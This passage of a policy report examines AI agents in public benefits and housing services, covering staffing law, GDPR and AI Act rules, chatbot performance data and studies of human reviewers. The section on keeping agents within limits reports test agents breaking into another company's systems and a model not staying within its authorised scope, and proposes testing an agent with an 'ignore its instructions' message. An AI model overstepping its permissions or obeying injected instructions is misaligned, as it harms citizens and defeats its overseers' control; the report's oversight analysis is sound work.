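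Demonstration projects could become a large exception. As the National Agricultural Law Center notes, the Act lets USDA "waive any requirement" to the extent that a project needs it. By July 2026, USDA had used the same power to let 23 states restrict which foods people can buy with SNAP. But USDA would still have to approve any application to test contractors, and the May memo does not mention any approvals.

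North Carolina has read OPM's advice more narrowly. The state's health department (NCDHHS) told counties in *Merit Based Requirements for Eligibility Determination Functions for FNS SNAP* (2025) that someone hired through one county's merit system could decide SNAP cases for another county through a contract agency. The same might apply to retired merit staff. On this reading, whether a worker may decide cases depends on how she was originally selected rather than who pays her now, which makes the boundary between official and contractor less clear than the toolkit suggests.

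The agency has been more cautious about software. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Process and Technology Improvement Grants* (2026), published six days after the May memo, offers states and their partners up to $5 million, but only for types of automation that the agency has already accepted as major changes. The grants will not fund projects that need a waiver, and chatbots that answer questions must follow the guidance on contractors. A state can therefore ask to try contractors in certification but cannot use this grant to try an AI agent there.

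More states are using the freedom they already have. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service describes a "noticeable rise" in reports of major changes involving contractors and automation in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (Federal Register notice 2026-00091, January 2026). It expects 20 of the 53 state agencies to send 40 notices a year, 33 of them for major changes. Its previous estimate assumed 13 agencies. These figures are forecasts of notices and combine automation with other changes, so they do not show how many bots are in use.

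The notice also describes a state's duty to report every quarter on how it processes applications, from the quarter before a major change until a year after the change is fully introduced. The state must give separate figures for households with an elderly or disabled member, and the agency can ask for more data, including on payment accuracy. In May the agency sought final clearance for this reporting and invited comments until 22 June, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Comment Request* (2026).

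The agency's new name has not changed any of this, because renaming an agency does not repeal a statute. It became the USDA Food and Nutrition Administration on 1 June 2026, as part of a reorganisation that was still under way in October, with most staff relocations on hold (Heckman, 2026, *USDA reshapes its food assistance agency, but employee relocations remain on hold*). The agency has promised that the change will not disrupt its programmes and has announced no new staffing or automation rules as part of it. The automation memo was still on USDA's website in late August.

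Congress could let states hire private firms to certify households for benefits. A farm bill before the House in April would have done this, and would have stopped such contracts from counting as major changes, according to the Food Research & Action Center (FRAC, 2026), an anti-hunger group that opposes the proposal. The bill would have banned financial conflicts of interest and explicit incentives to delay or deny benefits. The House later passed a farm bill, but the Senate had not done so by 1 October. According to Grist's *Has the farm bill hit a dead end?*, Congress was unlikely to finish one this year.

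### European rules on automated decisions

Who employs the person making the decision matters less in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public agency will usually need the last exception.

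In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to get around the word "solely" by having an official click "approve" after the software has in effect decided. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might get no explanation of the score, since the lender might be unable to give one and SCHUFA would not have to.

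The case was about private credit, but the reasoning seems to apply to an agency whose officials nearly always accept an AI agent's recommendation. If a European housing official approved every priority the agent suggested, a tenant could argue that the agent had made the decision. High agreement alone should not be enough to prove this, because officials will also often agree with an agent that is usually right. How they respond when the agent is wrong would be better evidence.

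Britain used to have much the same rule as the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now permits most significant automated decisions, provided that the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, organisations must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can define the term more closely in regulations. The Act does not set a minimum review time or require the reviewer to be a public employee.

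The Act remains stricter about sensitive data, including health data, which affects the damp case. If an agent lowered the tenant's priority after weighing her son's cough, the council would probably need either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a basis in law or contract. The same conditions could apply if the agent raises an emergency on its own, since a decision can be significant even when it helps the tenant. The landlord's duty to act within 24 hours may provide part of the legal basis, but a council should settle this before it uses the agent. The council avoids the problem if an official makes the decision and is genuinely involved in it.

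The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, with exceptions for some narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

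These rules do not require a person to approve every benefit decision. An agency might comply with the AI Act through a well-designed audit and a working stop button, but still breach the GDPR if nobody took a real part in a decision that no law allowed it to automate. The overseer could also be a contractor.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

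Germany draws a line closer to SNAP's. Since 2017, its general administrative procedure law has allowed fully automated decisions only if a legal provision permits them and they involve neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. The rule does not specify how accurate the software must be.

### American rules on public work

For US federal work, the main boundary is the rule on "inherently governmental" functions. The Federal Activities Inventory Reform Act of 1998 defines these as functions "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform them. They include using discretion in applying federal authority and making decisions that bind the government. Gathering information for officials and advising them do not count, so the rule allows a contractor to inspect a building and recommend a repair.

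Under 2011 guidance from the White House's procurement policy office, a function is inherently governmental if it involves discretion that commits the government to one course of action when others were available. It may not be if existing rules limit the choice to an acceptable range and officials give final approval or regular oversight. By this test, officials keep a function only nominally if they sign a contractor's recommendations without the time or knowledge to question them.

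Congress wrote the rule for contractors, long before anyone proposed giving such work to an AI agent. An agency that runs its own software has not handed a function to a private firm in the ordinary sense. But if a company builds and operates the agent, and officials routinely adopt its choices, the arrangement looks much more like contracting out. The federal rule does not apply to states running SNAP, which is one reason the merit clause matters there.

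New York has tried to regulate both human review and public employment. The LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government) became law in December 2024. In its original form, it barred state agencies from using automated systems for public benefits, or for other decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare, without continuing "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system and its risks, be trained in its use, and have the authority to change its decisions.

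The Act also barred agencies from using such a system to dismiss or displace state employees, cut their ordinary hours, or transfer their existing duties to the software. Taken literally, the ban on transferring duties would block much of the three-layer design, because letting an agent take calls that state employees now answer transfers a duty even if everybody keeps their job. An agency could still use an agent for extra work, such as replying on Sunday nights when nobody is on duty.

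Legislators amended the Act in early 2025, focusing its disclosure duties on tools for employment decisions and adding an inventory of the state's AI systems. The 2024 wording is therefore a better guide to how a legislature might draft such protections than to what New York's agencies must do now. Its two aims, protecting jobs and ensuring proper human review, are also distinct. A state can protect every caseworker's job but assign each of them too many files to review any properly, and a good review process might need fewer people than the state employs today.

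### Does it matter who does the work?

SNAP's merit rule and the inherently governmental rule both restrict who may perform a task. A government could instead set standards for the result, such as a minimum share of correct decisions, a deadline and a guaranteed fair appeal, and let civil servants, contractors or software do the work if they met those standards.

FRAC's *SNAP Merit Staff Preserve Program Integrity* supports merit staffing with examples of contracting failures in several states. In Texas, contractors who did not know the policies caused more errors and larger backlogs. In Wisconsin, firms running a cash-assistance pilot were allowed to keep unspent money, and they kept tens of millions of dollars meant for poor families. When Congress relaxed the merit rules for unemployment insurance during the pandemic, merit staff had to correct the mistakes of poorly trained outside workers.

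These cases justify caution, but they do not isolate the effect of who did the work. FRAC is an advocacy group and chose examples that support its view. The unemployment offices were facing an extraordinary number of claims. Wisconsin's problem came from a badly written contract, which a government could fix without requiring civil servants to do the work.

FRAC also supplies some of the best evidence for the other side. In 2023, with the merit rule in force, all but four states missed the federal target of processing 95 per cent of applications on time. FRAC plausibly blames underfunding and understaffing. Even so, a household waiting for food benefits gains little from the fact that its caseworker was properly hired. A state can't learn from a staffing rule whether its decisions are right or its applicants are waiting too long. SNAP measures payment errors separately, and states with high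 error rates will soon have to pay part of the cost of benefits.

Another advantage of standards is that they treat software and people alike. It is hard to explain why a bot in New Mexico may register an application but a trained contractor may not, except by saying that the bot follows a fixed rule. If the concern is that a contractor will make mistakes, a state could test the contractor and the bot on the same applications.

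An accuracy standard only works if there is a correct answer to measure against. There normally is one when the question is whether a household's income is below a limit, but there may not be when an official decides whether to believe an applicant who has lost her papers, or whether a family should leave a damp flat. In those cases, "accuracy" would mean agreement with what experienced officials would have done. If an agency stops employing people who make such decisions, it will eventually have nobody qualified to set the standard.

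Standards can also reveal errors too late. A state may learn from a quarterly report that its new system has been cutting people off by mistake, but those households needed food during the quarter. An appeal can correct one case, and SNAP households that ask for a hearing promptly can usually keep their benefits until it ends. This does not help someone who never opened the letter or did not realize the decision was wrong.

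Supporters of standards can answer part of this. An agency can test software on old cases before using it on new ones, and it can check random closed cases instead of waiting for appeals. It can also suspend a contractor or an agent that falls below the required level, which is often harder to do with a whole department of civil servants. But these safeguards depend on honest measurement, and the people measuring may also have chosen the system and want it to succeed. An outsider can verify that a merit employee signed a refusal much more easily than they can verify a claim of 97 per cent accuracy.

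An official's signature is weak protection if she had no time to read the file. The case for reserving a decision for officials is therefore strongest where the rules leave room for judgement, or where the result takes away something a person needs. In those cases the law should both require an official and set a standard for her work. Where the rules allow only one answer and the result leaves the household no worse off, as with a true no-change report in Illinois, standards alone are probably enough. They should also count mistakes in the household's favour, since a family may have to repay SNAP benefits that the state gave it by mistake.

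## How well do AI agents deal with citizens?

An agency that judges software by its results needs to know whether citizens got what they came for. The available figures mostly count how many people used a service, and that service is usually a chatbot or a telephone menu rather than an AI agent. Such figures can show how much work software saves staff, but they show little about how well an AI agent would deal with a tenant who reports a mouldy wall.

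### The US Social Security phone line

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to about 74 million Americans. In 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned how long callers waited on its national phone line and asked for an audit. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) covers fiscal 2025, the year to the end of September. Software handled an average of almost 2.9 million calls a month that year, up from about 300,000 the year before.

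Two kinds of software answer these calls. An automated menu lets people check a claim, request proof of their benefits or order a replacement Medicare card at any hour. A chatbot answers 74 common questions in spoken conversation.

About 94 million calls reached the line during the year. Software handled 37 per cent of them and employees 35 per cent. About 25 million calls ended without service because the caller gave up, the lines were full or a callback failed. The agency cancels any callback its staff have not made by the end of the day.

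A call counts as "handled" if software responded and the call never reached an employee, whether or not the caller's problem was resolved. The agency counts a caller as abandoning the automated system only if she hangs up before giving a response or completing a task, as 3.8 million people did between May and September. Someone who asks about disability payments, hears an answer about retirement and hangs up therefore seems to count as served.

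The agency's survey can't correct this. In fiscal 2025, 87 per cent of the callers who answered it said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact, but only people who spoke to an employee could take part. Callers who dealt only with software can leave comments on the agency's website. It would be better to count how many of them rang again within a week or turned up at a local office.

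KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a call from John McGing, a former Social Security employee, who rang on behalf of his son to ask how to prevent overpayments, which the government can later claim back. The chatbot kept giving stock answers to other questions, and pressing keys on his phone did nothing. Eventually it malfunctioned and put him through to a person. If he had hung up shortly before that, the call might have been counted in the figures as successfully handled by the chatbot.

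The figures behind the tenfold increase in automated calls are not directly comparable either. The agency used a different phone system for most of fiscal 2024, and the auditors did not check that year's figures. Until April 2025, the agency also counted responses rather than calls, so it counted a person who asked about a replacement card and then about an office address twice.

### Did the software shorten the waits?

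The agency served 65 per cent more callers than in the previous year, and its main measure of waiting improved. The auditors credit both the new phone system, which includes the chatbot, and changes in staffing. The effects of the two are hard to separate, as the monthly figures show.

| Month | Callers served | Average speed of answer | Staff available for the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 4.6 million | 12.7 minutes | 4,672 |
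| January 2025 | 7.1 million | 29.7 minutes | 4,518 |
| May 2025 | 5.1 million | 11.6 minutes | 4,099 |
| June 2025 | 4.9 million | 13.3 minutes | 4,052 |
| July 2025 | 5.3 million | 7.5 minutes | 5,032 |
| September 2025 | 5.1 million | 7.0 minutes | 4,899 |

In July the agency began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees a day to the phone line, and the average time to answer a call fell by almost half. Software is an unlikely cause of such a sudden drop, since it had been taking calls all year.

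Between January and May, however, the average fell by more than half while the agency was losing phone staff. Software may have helped, but demand also dropped. By May, SSA was serving two million fewer callers a month than in January. It attributes the rush of calls early in the year to a new law that affected the benefits of more than 3.2 million people.

The measure also makes waits look shorter than they are, because it counts anyone who accepts the first callback offer as having waited zero minutes. In September, when the official average was 7 minutes, people who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about an hour. Over the whole year, callers who stayed on the line waited an average of 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. SSA no longer publishes that figure.

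Reassigning staff may have moved some of the queue from the national phone line to field offices, whose employees do not serve visitors on days when they answer the line. SSA managers told the auditors they had found no major problems at local offices, but the auditors did not verify this.

Software seems to have taken work off employees. It handled about 31 million more calls than in the previous year, while the total number of callers served rose by only about 27 million. If the unaudited figures for 2024 are right, employees dealt with about four million fewer callers. This is a gain if the callers who spoke only to software got what they needed.

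An AI agent would have to do much more than this system does. To help McGing, it would need to open his son's record, work out which changes could lead to an overpayment and explain what to report and when. The chatbot chooses from a list of answers, and the menu follows fixed steps, so neither their failures nor the number of calls they take shows whether an agent would succeed.

However, an agent could inherit the chatbot's problem with inaccurate policy information, and it may act on a mistake that a chatbot would only repeat. Marcela Escobar-Alava, formerly SSA's chief information officer, told KFF Health News that her team had worked on a similar bot but wanted to clean up the policy information behind it before release. She served under the previous administration, and SSA did not answer the reporter's questions, so this is only her account.

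### South Korea's AI Government24

On 9 March 2026 South Korea's Ministry of the Interior and Safety began a public pilot of AI Government24, which adds conversational search to the national website for certificates, benefits and other applications. People can describe what they need in ordinary words, and the software may ask a question before it recommends a service. The pilot covers 10,080 kinds of application, according to the ministry's work report, *2026년 행정안전부(경찰청·소방청) 업무보고* (2026).

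*주민등록등본 등 AI로 신청부터 발급까지...연말부터 '대화형 민원서류 발급' 도입*, by 김, reports ministry figures showing that the pilot had 28.48 million cumulative users and handled 30.46 million queries in about three months. The cumulative figure may count the same person more than once. The software made 21.1 million recommendations, and 11.58 million of them (54.9 per cent) led to an application.

An application is better evidence of success than a "handled" call, but 93 per cent of the queries were keywords, such as the name of a certificate. Most of these people probably knew what they wanted, and an ordinary search box might have found it. Only 7 per cent of queries were full sentences, and the overall rate doesn't show whether the software interpreted them correctly. Suppose recommendations divided in the same proportions as queries. The overall rate would still be 54.9 per cent if keywords led to an application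 59 per cent of the time and sentences never did. The ministry should publish the two rates separately, especially because teenagers and people in their sixties used sentences more than other age groups.

The rate also doesn't show whether the software left out a benefit. A reporter tested the pilot for Dong-Ilbo's *“이사할 때 필요한 서류 알려줘” 정부24, AI로 얼마나 편해졌을까* (2026). When asked which documents a person needs when moving house, it usefully suggested forwarding post and changing the address for tax papers as well as registering the move. When asked about documents for a birth, it first checked where the reporter lived, then offered two services in that district of Seoul, but it did not name national benefits such as the parental allowance. A parent who applied for one of the two services would count towards the 54.9 per cent, even if she never learned about the national benefits.

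The reporter also tried the button for reading answers aloud, which would help older and visually impaired people, but got a technical error message. This was a brief test early in the pilot, so it can't show how common such failures were. Each answer came with a confidence rating and an honest warning to check important information with the responsible office, which leaves the checking to people who asked because they didn't know the answer.

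A separate Korean pilot, the AI National Secretary, is closer to an agent. Users can request a copy of their resident registration in the Naver or KakaoTalk app and receive it after proving their identity once, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety Launches Pilot Service* (2026). The ministry reports that 89.8 per cent of responses to the service were positive, but this figure measures users' opinions, not whether they got the right document.

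The ministry plans to let AI Government24 issue documents in a similar way from the end of 2026, starting with resident registration and land records. From 2027 it intends to link its main services into one personal assistant (박, 2026, *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*). Certificates are a sensible place to start because people request them often, they involve little discretion, and anyone can see whether the right one arrived. For the same reasons, success with certificates would be weak evidence that an agent could tell a family which benefits to claim.

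### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners understand the city's rules. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, found it giving illegal advice. It told landlords that they did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, employers that they could take a share of workers' tips, and shopkeepers that they could refuse cash. The city strengthened the chatbot's warnings but kept it online. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said that he would shut it down to save money.

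Usage figures and a satisfaction survey might both have missed these errors. A landlord who wanted to turn away a tenant with a voucher might have been satisfied with the answer, and the tenant might never have known about the conversation. To find such errors, the city had to compare the answers with the law, as the reporters did.

Britain's Government Digital Service was more cautious with GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions using content from the government's website. In its first public pilot, in 2023, almost 70 per cent of users who responded found the answers useful, but the service judged them not yet accurate enough for GOV.UK. It also found that some people dismissed the risk of error because they trusted GOV.UK, so a wrong answer can do more harm on an official site.

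In January 2026 the British government announced a pilot with the AI company Anthropic to build an agent that would help people look for work. The pilot could provide much better evidence about agents if the government publishes how many job seekers got correct help as well as how many used the agent.

### What do existing benchmarks test?

Ideally, an agency would find errors like New York's before launch. Developers often test AI models with benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) examined the design of existing benchmarks to see whether they give public agencies the information they need. They did not test any agents themselves.

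One study collected more than 1,300 papers and classified them with a language model, using instructions developed on a sample of 54 hand-labelled papers. A suitable benchmark had to divide work into linked tasks, use realistic tasks and data, cover work specific to the public sector, and report both cost and fairness. No benchmark met all these criteria. Of the benchmark papers, 20.7 per cent reported cost, 1.9 per cent reported fairness, and only one reported both. Only eight benchmarks combined linked tasks with public-sector work, on subjects such as courts, climate finance and logistics. A council that wanted to compare agents for housing repairs would find little help in these benchmarks.

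The classification was not entirely reliable. The language model and the human readers had an agreement score of only 29 per cent on whether a benchmark used linked tasks, while a common threshold for moderate reliability is 60 per cent. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that their conclusion still holds because the human readers were generally stricter. They were stricter on linked tasks and realism, but they classed more papers as specific to the public sector than the model did (23.5 per cent against 15.2 per cent). The shortage of public-sector benchmarks may therefore be slightly less severe than the main results suggest. The finding that no benchmark is complete is firmer, because so few papers reported fairness at all.

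### Testing an agent on whole cases

The council in the damp example could build its own test from old cases. It would need to score whole cases as well as individual tasks, because small error rates add up. Suppose a case has six steps, from taking the report to telling the tenant about her appointment, and the agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it will complete about 89 per cent of cases without a mistake.

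The council should also run every case several times, because a language model may respond differently to the same message. Rystrøm and colleagues consider this kind of reliability important but left it out of their criteria because researchers define it in too many ways. Suppose the council runs 100 cases five times each and the agent succeeds in 90 per cent of the runs. If the same ten cases fail every time, the council can find out what they have in common and send similar ones to an official. If the failures are random, only about 59 of the cases will succeed in all five runs, and the council cannot tell in advance which ones are risky. Running each case only once would give a score of about 90 per cent in both situations.

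Cost per conversation can be misleading too. Suppose an agent costs $1 a conversation and an employee costs $10 a call. If the agent handles 60 of 100 cases itself and passes 40 to employees, the total is $500, half the $1,000 it would cost for employees to take every call. But if 20 of the agent's 60 answers are wrong, and each mistake leads to two more calls to employees, the total rises to $900. The council would save only $100, before counting any harm to tenants. The useful measure is therefore the cost per correctly resolved case, including the work the agent leaves for other people.

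A small test may also fail to show that the agent makes more mistakes with some groups of tenants. If only 20 of 200 test cases come from people who write in a second language, the 13 per cent error rate in the earlier example would mean two or three mistakes, which could easily be due to chance. The council should include many more of these cases than the group's share of the population would suggest, and report the results separately. The MAPS benchmark similarly compares agents' performance in 11 languages. The council should also test the telephone and read-aloud versions, since a correct written answer doesn't help a tenant who can't read it.

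Old cases are an imperfect test because the officials who closed them may have been wrong. A surveyor should therefore reassess the difficult ones before the council treats the original decisions as correct. The next stage could be a trial in which the agent works on new reports and records what it would do, while officials continue to make every decision.

### Keeping an agent within its limits

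The strongest AI models of 2026 are far more capable than the software behind most of these services, and would probably cope better with McGing's question. But a more capable agent won't necessarily stay within its limits. In July, agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to an August review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised scope in internal tests. Answering tenants is very different work, but these cases are a good reason not to rely on written instructions alone.

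On 4 June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added a section on agents to the government's technical standard for AI. The section gives detailed guidance on other controls and describes good design, but it does not report how well the controls work in practice.

Agents that deal with citizens first need narrow permissions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Design* rules require agencies to give each agent its own identity and access only to the information and tools it needs. In the damp service, giving the agent a login that can't lower a case's priority is a stronger safeguard than telling it not to. The login should also give access only to the records of the tenant who is asking. The council could then test these limits by sending the agent a message that tells it to ignore its instructions and describe the neighbour's repairs.

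Some permitted actions still need confirmation. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Background* page suggests prior approval for sensitive actions such as payments, entitlements and mass notifications. Mass notifications are easy to overlook, but a council can't unsend a message telling 20,000 tenants that their repairs are complete. The standard could be stronger here. It requires agencies to provide for human intervention in irreversible or high-risk actions, but only recommends that they maintain approval for using high-impact tools.

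The agent in the damp case may still raise an emergency without waiting for approval, but in less urgent cases the tenant can help confirm the report. Before filing it, the agent should read back the main facts and ask the tenant whether they are right. An identity check is not enough, because it doesn't show that the agent has understood the request.

Officials can only investigate a mistake if the agent leaves a record. In *Whole of AI lifecycle*, the Digital Transformation Agency asks agencies to keep records that trace outcomes back to an agent's actions, and suggests saving the model's step-by-step reasoning. This reasoning may help a reviewer, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. A list of the records the agent opened, the changes it made and the messages it sent is better evidence.

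Keeping logs can conflict with privacy. AI Government24 masks personal information and deletes the data as soon as a conversation ends, according to the ministry. This protects people who ask about infertility treatment or debt, but it could leave a citizen with no way to show that the software misled her. A service that takes actions needs to keep at least a restricted log of them for as long as the citizen can complain.

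The Australian standard also requires accessible ways for an agent to pass people to staff. These are of little use if there are too few staff to answer. At Social Security in March 2025, 29.4 per cent of attempts to reach an employee got a message saying that the lines were full. An agency should measure how long people wait after they ask for a person and how many give up. It should also plan for more requests if citizens begin to use agents of their own.

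Finally, staff must be able to stop the agent. The standard requires agencies to set technical requirements for "kill switches", and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Introduction* recommends restoring the last safe state afterwards. Restoring a database won't undo a contractor's visit or get help to a tenant who has just reported an emergency, so the switch should also send every open case to a member of staff and keep the logs. The council should rehearse this on a Sunday night, when the agent might otherwise be the only one answering tenants.

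## How well do human reviewers catch errors?

A stop switch is useful only if somebody notices that the agent has gone wrong, and in a public service that person is usually an official with a queue of files. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, which found that 74 per cent relied mainly on human evaluation. There is much less evidence on how many errors human reviewers find. In one careful recent experiment, people checking an agent's work caught about 39 per cent of its hidden mistakes, although the work was programming rather than public casework.

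### Ben Green's argument

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals on human oversight, mostly from Europe and North America. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials remain free to disagree with the algorithm. The other seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", which in practice means that reviewers can override the system, understand it and weigh other information.

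Green argues that people mostly can't do what these rules require. In the studies he reviews, people often reject good advice and accept bad advice. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly depart from risk scores, but often to detain defendants whose scores favored release. Giving people the power to override is therefore not enough, because they tend to use it in the wrong cases.

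Catching errors is hard partly because the agency asks its staff to pick out the bad predictions of an algorithm it adopted because the algorithm predicts better than they do. Green takes this point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "ironies of automation".

Green also argues that a rule people can't follow may be worse than useless, because it makes a doubtful system look safe. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a risk score to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and defended it partly by saying that staff would use their own discretion. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green replies that a score serves a purpose only if it changes some sentences,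 so it has to be good enough to do that. He says officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. He adds that oversight rules shift blame for a bad system towards the person reviewing its output.

Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that its staff can oversee it, and then to get approval from the public or an elected body. He doesn't propose removing the reviewer, but he accepts that software should do most of the deciding where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved reliable.

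Green's objection is strong, but most of the evidence behind it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit a crime next year, which a judge can't check in a file. Some of an agent's errors, such as a wrong date or a mismatched earlier case, are easier to check. The objection therefore applies most strongly to judgements such as the agent's "routine" rating.

In Allegheny County, however, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff overrode many of the wrong scores the tool displayed (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). The staff may have done better than Green's other examples would suggest because they had the caller's allegations and the county's own records as well as the score.

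### Do officials defer to algorithms?

Experiments on public decisions give mixed support to automation bias, the usual explanation for poor review. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed participants a prediction that a teacher would perform well or badly, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. If people deferred more to machines, they would have followed the algorithm more often than the expert.

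Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the human expert in either the first study, of 605 people, or the second, of 904. The second study also varied the teacher's apparent ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. A reviewer with automation bias accepts the machine's advice too readily for everybody, while one with selective adherence does so when the advice fits a stereotype. An agency could therefore have an ordinary override rate and still leave errors about one group uncorrected.

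The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study doesn't show how long such alertness lasts.

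The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, later ran a larger test with professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game about repaying a loan. The researchers used the results to train two types of model to predict how well an applicant would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models ignored both characteristics.

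Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy each chose between 12 pairs of applicants. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair AI and a third the generic one. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers told everyone with an AI which kind it was, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

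Despite the warning, people relied on the generic AI no less than others relied on the fair one. Professionals who worked alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians.

Although these professionals picked up the AI's bias, they often overrode its advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, and as a group they earned no more than people who had no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues don't report how many overrides were wrong, but the lost earnings suggest that many were.

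EU Policy Lab (2025), in the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. The experiment gives clearer evidence that oversight failed to stop it. In Gaudeul and colleagues' own analysis, personal preferences had about the same influence with either AI as with none, although they also write that people followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences, which would be selective adherence. Participants had only a few euros at stake, and the applicants were presented as rows in a table. The result is still worrying for any agency that plans to deal with a biased system by warning its reviewers.

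### Checking an agent's finished work

In all of these experiments people received a score or a recommendation, whereas someone reviewing an agent's work receives something that looks complete. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew the programming language Python. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In another two it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, a mistake that broke a written requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

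The silent defects most closely match the errors that worry a council, such as a file about damp that looks tidy but relies on the wrong earlier case.

| Silent defects in the experiment | Share that participants fixed |
|---|---|
| All tasks with a usable result | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| First round | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round, after seeing their first results | 18 of 35 (51%) |
| Beginners in Python (6 people) | 17% |
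| Intermediate (23 people) | 39% |
| Advanced (7 people) | 57% |
| Task straight after a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| One correct task in between | 1 of 11 (9%) |

Participants rarely knew that they had missed a defect. Of the 43 misses with a confidence rating, 34 were rated four or five out of five. Skill in Python helped participants find defects, though the groups of beginners and advanced programmers were tiny. Frequent use of AI agents didn't help. An agency could easily make the mistake of choosing reviewers who are comfortable with the software over those who know the work.

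If an agent makes 40 errors in 1,000 cases, a reviewer with a 39 per cent detection rate stops about 16 and approves about 24. In the earlier cost example, that is enough to justify prior approval only if wrong overrides are left out of the calculation. But the figure doesn't transfer directly to a housing office. The participants were mostly in their twenties and were not professional reviewers, and no tenant would suffer if they missed something. On the other hand, a third of their tasks contained a silent defect, far more than an official would see in a normal week. The rate also varied from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest, which suggests that an agency will need a separate figure for each kind of error.

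Some plans assume a much higher rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags possible payment errors and staff correct them. Its main case assumes that the AI flags 80 per cent of the errors it could detect and that reviewers correct 80 per cent of the real errors among the flags, so together they fix 64 per cent of detectable errors. This may be reasonable, because a flag shows the reviewer where to look, and the programmers had no such help. If reviewers corrected only 39 per cent, though, the combined figure would fall to 31 per cent. In the simulation, with flags and ordinary review together, 24 state agencies and other jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors if reviewers correct 60 per cent of the flagged errors, and 27 reach it if they correct all of them. An agency relying on such a plan would need to measure the correction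 rate with its own staff.

A little evidence comes from benefits work itself. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when its answers were accurate. That condition matters because a reviewer's job is to deal with inaccurate answers.

### Why do reviewers miss errors?

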